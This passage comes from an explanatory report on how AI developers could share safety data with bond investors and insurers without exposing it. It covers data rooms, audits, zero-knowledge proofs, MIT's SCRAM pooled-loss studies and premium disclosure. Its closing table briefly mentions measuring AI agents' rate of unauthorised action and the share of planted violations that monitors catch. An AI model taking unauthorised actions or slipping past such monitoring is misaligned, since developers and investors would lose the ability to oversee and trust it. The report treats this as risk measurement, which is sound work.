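| Public summary with a restricted data room | Raw records, from everyone outside the room | The records themselves |
| Auditor who publishes only findings | Raw records, from investors as well | The audit's scope, method and conclusions |
| Cryptographic proofs and secure computation | Each company's data | A specific claim or an industry total |
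| Publication of premiums and policy terms | All technical records | What an insurer charged, and for what cover |

In a data room, a company lets selected outsiders read confidential documents under contract. Companies often use a stricter version in takeovers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for AI audits. A "clean team" studies the documents in an isolated "clean room" and takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. A bond fund could send two analysts to examine a developer's logs, and they would be allowed to take out only an estimate of the expected loss. The public would get a redacted summary like those state laws already require.

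Investors would learn the most from this design, but every extra reader increases the chance of a leak. If each firm has an independent 1% yearly chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five firms and 35% with 43, the number of dedicated catastrophe bond vehicles on Morningstar's list. A confidentiality agreement also wouldn't stop a court from ordering a fund to hand over its notes.

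If a developer's own shares trade publicly, investors who learned something important about it in the data room generally could not trade those shares until the information became public. This would interfere with Reti and Weil's suggestion that bondholders hedge by betting against technology shares. Funds might respond by sending separate analysts to the data room who never spoke to their share traders.

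### Auditors who publish only their findings

If only the auditor sees the raw records, far fewer people can leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report while outsiders get a summary. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next assurance level $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million annual audit would add one percentage point to the yearly cost of a $100 million bond, but only 0.2 points to that of a $500 million bond.

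The usual audit conclusion would not help investors much, such as Brundage and colleagues' example of a three-week evaluation that found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An auditor could help more by publishing ranges, for example that a developer's agents face between 5,000 and 20,000 risky situations a year. In the earlier calculation based on AISI's attack test, outsiders' guesses about that number could differ by a factor of 100. The published range would reduce this to a factor of four without revealing the exact volume of business.

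Even an accurate finding can mislead if readers apply it too broadly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may check a well-controlled flagship product but not a riskier internal tool, or that a developer may relax a filter after the audit. Secure public products also offer little protection if thieves can reach the model weights through a poorly guarded research system. The published findings should therefore list the systems and settings the auditor examined and those it did not.

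They also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This could restore some of the pressure to disclose that disclosure costs remove in Verrecchia's model. Investors cannot tell whether a silent developer is protecting a trade secret or hiding bad results, but an auditor working under a strict confidentiality agreement may be able to.

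### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its incident log every day. The fingerprints would not reveal the entries, but changing an entry later would create a mismatch with the published fingerprint. At the end of the year, the developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the log contained fewer than 50 serious incidents, and investors could check the proof themselves.

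The proof would still succeed if staff had left incidents out of the log. To deal with omissions, Brundage and colleagues propose tamper-evident logging across a company's systems, along with hardware that can verify what its chips have run. Both belong to their highest assurance level, which is not yet feasible.

Secure hardware can also protect a test while it runs, ideally by preventing the auditor from copying the model and the developer from seeing the test questions. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

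### What MIT's SCRAM project could and could not price

Secure computation lets several companies calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose three developers had 4, 7 and 9 incidents. They agree on secret adjustments of +31, −12 and −19, which add up to zero. Each developer adds its adjustment to its count and sends the result to a server, which receives 35, −5 and −10. The server adds these and gets 20, the correct total, without learning any developer's count.

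MIT's Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement platform, introduced in *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020), uses encryption to achieve a similar result. Each company encrypts its data, the server adds the encrypted figures, and nobody can read the total until every participant uses its own key to help unlock it. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, companies had often refused to pool such data through a trusted third party because the third party might suffer a breach.

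According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large companies (a later paper says six) with average revenues of $24 billion supplied data on 50 security incidents over two years for the first trial. Failures to stop malware, block unauthorised network connections and manage security logs each cost more than $1 million in total. Every company said it had blocked the unauthorised connections, yet they were a major source of losses. AI investors should be similarly cautious when a developer says it has a safeguard but gives no record of how well it works.

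Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, came closer to setting an insurance price. They used SCRAM to collect data from 25 large US firms in one industry, with combined annual revenue of more than $23 billion. The firms rated themselves on 22 security measures and reported incidents that had cost more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023. There were four such incidents, with total losses of $580,000:

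- The incident rate was 4 / (25 firms × 2.5 years) = 0.064 per firm per year.
- The average loss was $580,000 / 4 = $145,000.
- The expected loss was 0.064 × $145,000 = $9,280 per firm per year.

Reynolds and colleagues call $9,280 the "fair price" of insurance, before adding the insurer's expenses and profit. No firm had to reveal its losses to the researchers or to its competitors.

Four incidents are too few for a precise estimate. Random variation alone gives a 95% range of about 0.017 to 0.164 for the incident rate, which puts the price between $2,500 and $24,000 even if the average loss is right. The firms were surprised by how small the losses were, and several suspected that the firms willing to take part had better security than the rest of the industry.

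The adjustment for an individual firm's security has even weaker support. Reynolds and colleagues estimate that a firm with security 35% stronger than average would lose $1,732 a year, while their formula gives $49,723 for a firm with security 35% weaker. But they did not learn from SCRAM how secure the firms with losses had been, so they assumed that larger losses went with weaker security. They placed a $450,000 loss at 30% below average security and a $50,000 loss at 15% above, then fitted a curve through those points and the average. The result may be roughly right, but it is not evidence that firms with weaker security lost more.

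Other SCRAM studies have had more participants. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 83 municipalities. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) gives an incident rate of 0.016 a year and an average loss of $157,688 for a municipality with average security, which is an expected loss of about $2,500 a year. These figures could help a town buy ordinary insurance, but they are almost no help in pricing the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Pooled data on AI developers' routine losses would have the same limitation. Pooling their near misses would be more useful, since even five companies might have enough of them to show a trend.

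### Errors and leaks in pooled data

Secure computation makes bad data harder to find and correct because researchers can't see individual entries. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that one firm in the early SCRAM work supplied data in the wrong format, and that the system could calculate only counts and sums. Participants also had to enter data manually on computers kept off any network. An auditor would therefore have to check each AI developer's figures before encryption.

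Totals can also reveal more than participants expect. Reynolds and colleagues estimated the largest loss in their data at about $450,000 by combining the total with counts of incidents by size range. Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* showed mathematically that the platform's results could expose sensitive information about individual participants.

Frontier AI has so few developers that publishing only their combined total would still leave a serious risk of exposing one company's figures. If four of five developers compared their figures, they could subtract them from the total and learn the fifth's exactly. Adding a random error to the total would help, but an error large enough to hide one company would make a small group's total much less accurate. Suppose each developer has about ten incidents and the random error is also about ten. The total for five developers would be off by about 20%,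 while the total for 50 would be off by only 2%. Magrefty proposes methods for small groups, such as reporting clusters of similar values instead of exact figures.

Secure computation would suit a bond with an industry-wide trigger better than one covering a single company. Developers could use it to add up the risky tasks their agents carried out and the serious violations that occurred. Investors could then calculate the industry's violation rate without learning how much business any developer had. With only the combined rate, however, they could not charge a careless developer more than a careful one.

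### Publishing the insurance price

A developer could publish what insurers charged after examining its safety records, while keeping the records themselves private. Griffith (2005), in *Uncovering a Gatekeeper*, proposed this for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers company leaders against lawsuits over how they run the business. He argued that well-run companies should pay less, so investors could infer from premiums how insurers judged a company's management. Companies had little incentive to publish their policy details voluntarily, so he wanted US regulators to require them to disclose the premium, the policy limit, the retention (the part of a loss the company bears itself) and the insurer's name. Luo and Krivogorsky (2017), in *The materiality of directors' and officers' insurance information*, argue that such information meets the SEC's criteria for disclosure.

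A premium is hard to interpret without the policy's other terms. Suppose two AI developers each pay $2 million for $50 million of cover, but the first policy starts paying after a $10 million loss and the second only after a $200 million loss. If the insurers use similar pricing, they probably consider the second developer riskier, because it pays as much for cover against a much rarer event.

Later research suggests that D&O premiums do carry information. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters for a 2007 study and found that the underwriters considered a company's culture and its managers' character, which outsiders find hard to observe. Martin Boyer and Léa Stern reported in 2014 that Canadian companies that paid more per dollar of D&O cover when they went public had more volatile shares and poorer returns over the following year. In 2015, Stuart Gillan and Christine Panasian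 found that Canadian companies with higher premiums were more likely to face lawsuits.

This evidence provides a stronger case for publishing premiums for common AI losses than for catastrophes. Directors and officers (D&O) insurers can correct their prices because they see lawsuits every year, but insurers of rare AI catastrophes would have too few claims to do the same. Premiums also rise and fall with the amount of capital insurers have, so investors should compare developers that bought cover at about the same time.

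Publishing a developer's insurance terms would reveal little about its methods and weaknesses, but plaintiffs could learn from a published policy limit how much insurance money was available. Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators collect figures for the whole market, possibly including the number of AI policies, total premiums and the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. These figures would hide individual limits, but investors could not use them to compare developers.

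### Who needs to see each metric

Investors can compare risk estimates only if at least two parties can analyse the underlying figures. Two modelling firms did this for Beazley's PoleStar Re cyber bond, and their results went to investors. An AI developer could give those firms its most sensitive figures and let bond investors see incident records directly, because investors need to judge how the bond's trigger would apply to those incidents. Details of model-weight security are an exception, because they are too dangerous to share widely and nobody has a reliable way to turn them into a probability.

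| Metric | Narrowest audience that can use it for pricing | What that audience needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Two modelling firms | Scores from a common test, without the tasks or answers |
| Resistance of safeguards to misuse | Two modelling firms | Hours of expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards |
| Rate of unauthorised action | Bond investors under a confidentiality agreement | The rate, test conditions and scoring rule |
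| Incidents and near misses | Bond investors under a confidentiality agreement | The developer's audited counts and short descriptions |
| Time to detect and report | Bond investors under a confidentiality agreement | Dates of the incident, its discovery and the report |
| Security of model weights | One auditor, subject to rechecking by another | Full access, with only a pass or fail for investors |
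| Monitoring coverage | Two modelling firms | Share of activity monitored and share of planted violations caught |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Two modelling firms | Hours of agent activity, with and without internet access |
| Insurance premiums and terms | Bond investors under a confidentiality agreement | Premium, limit, retention, exclusions and purchase date |
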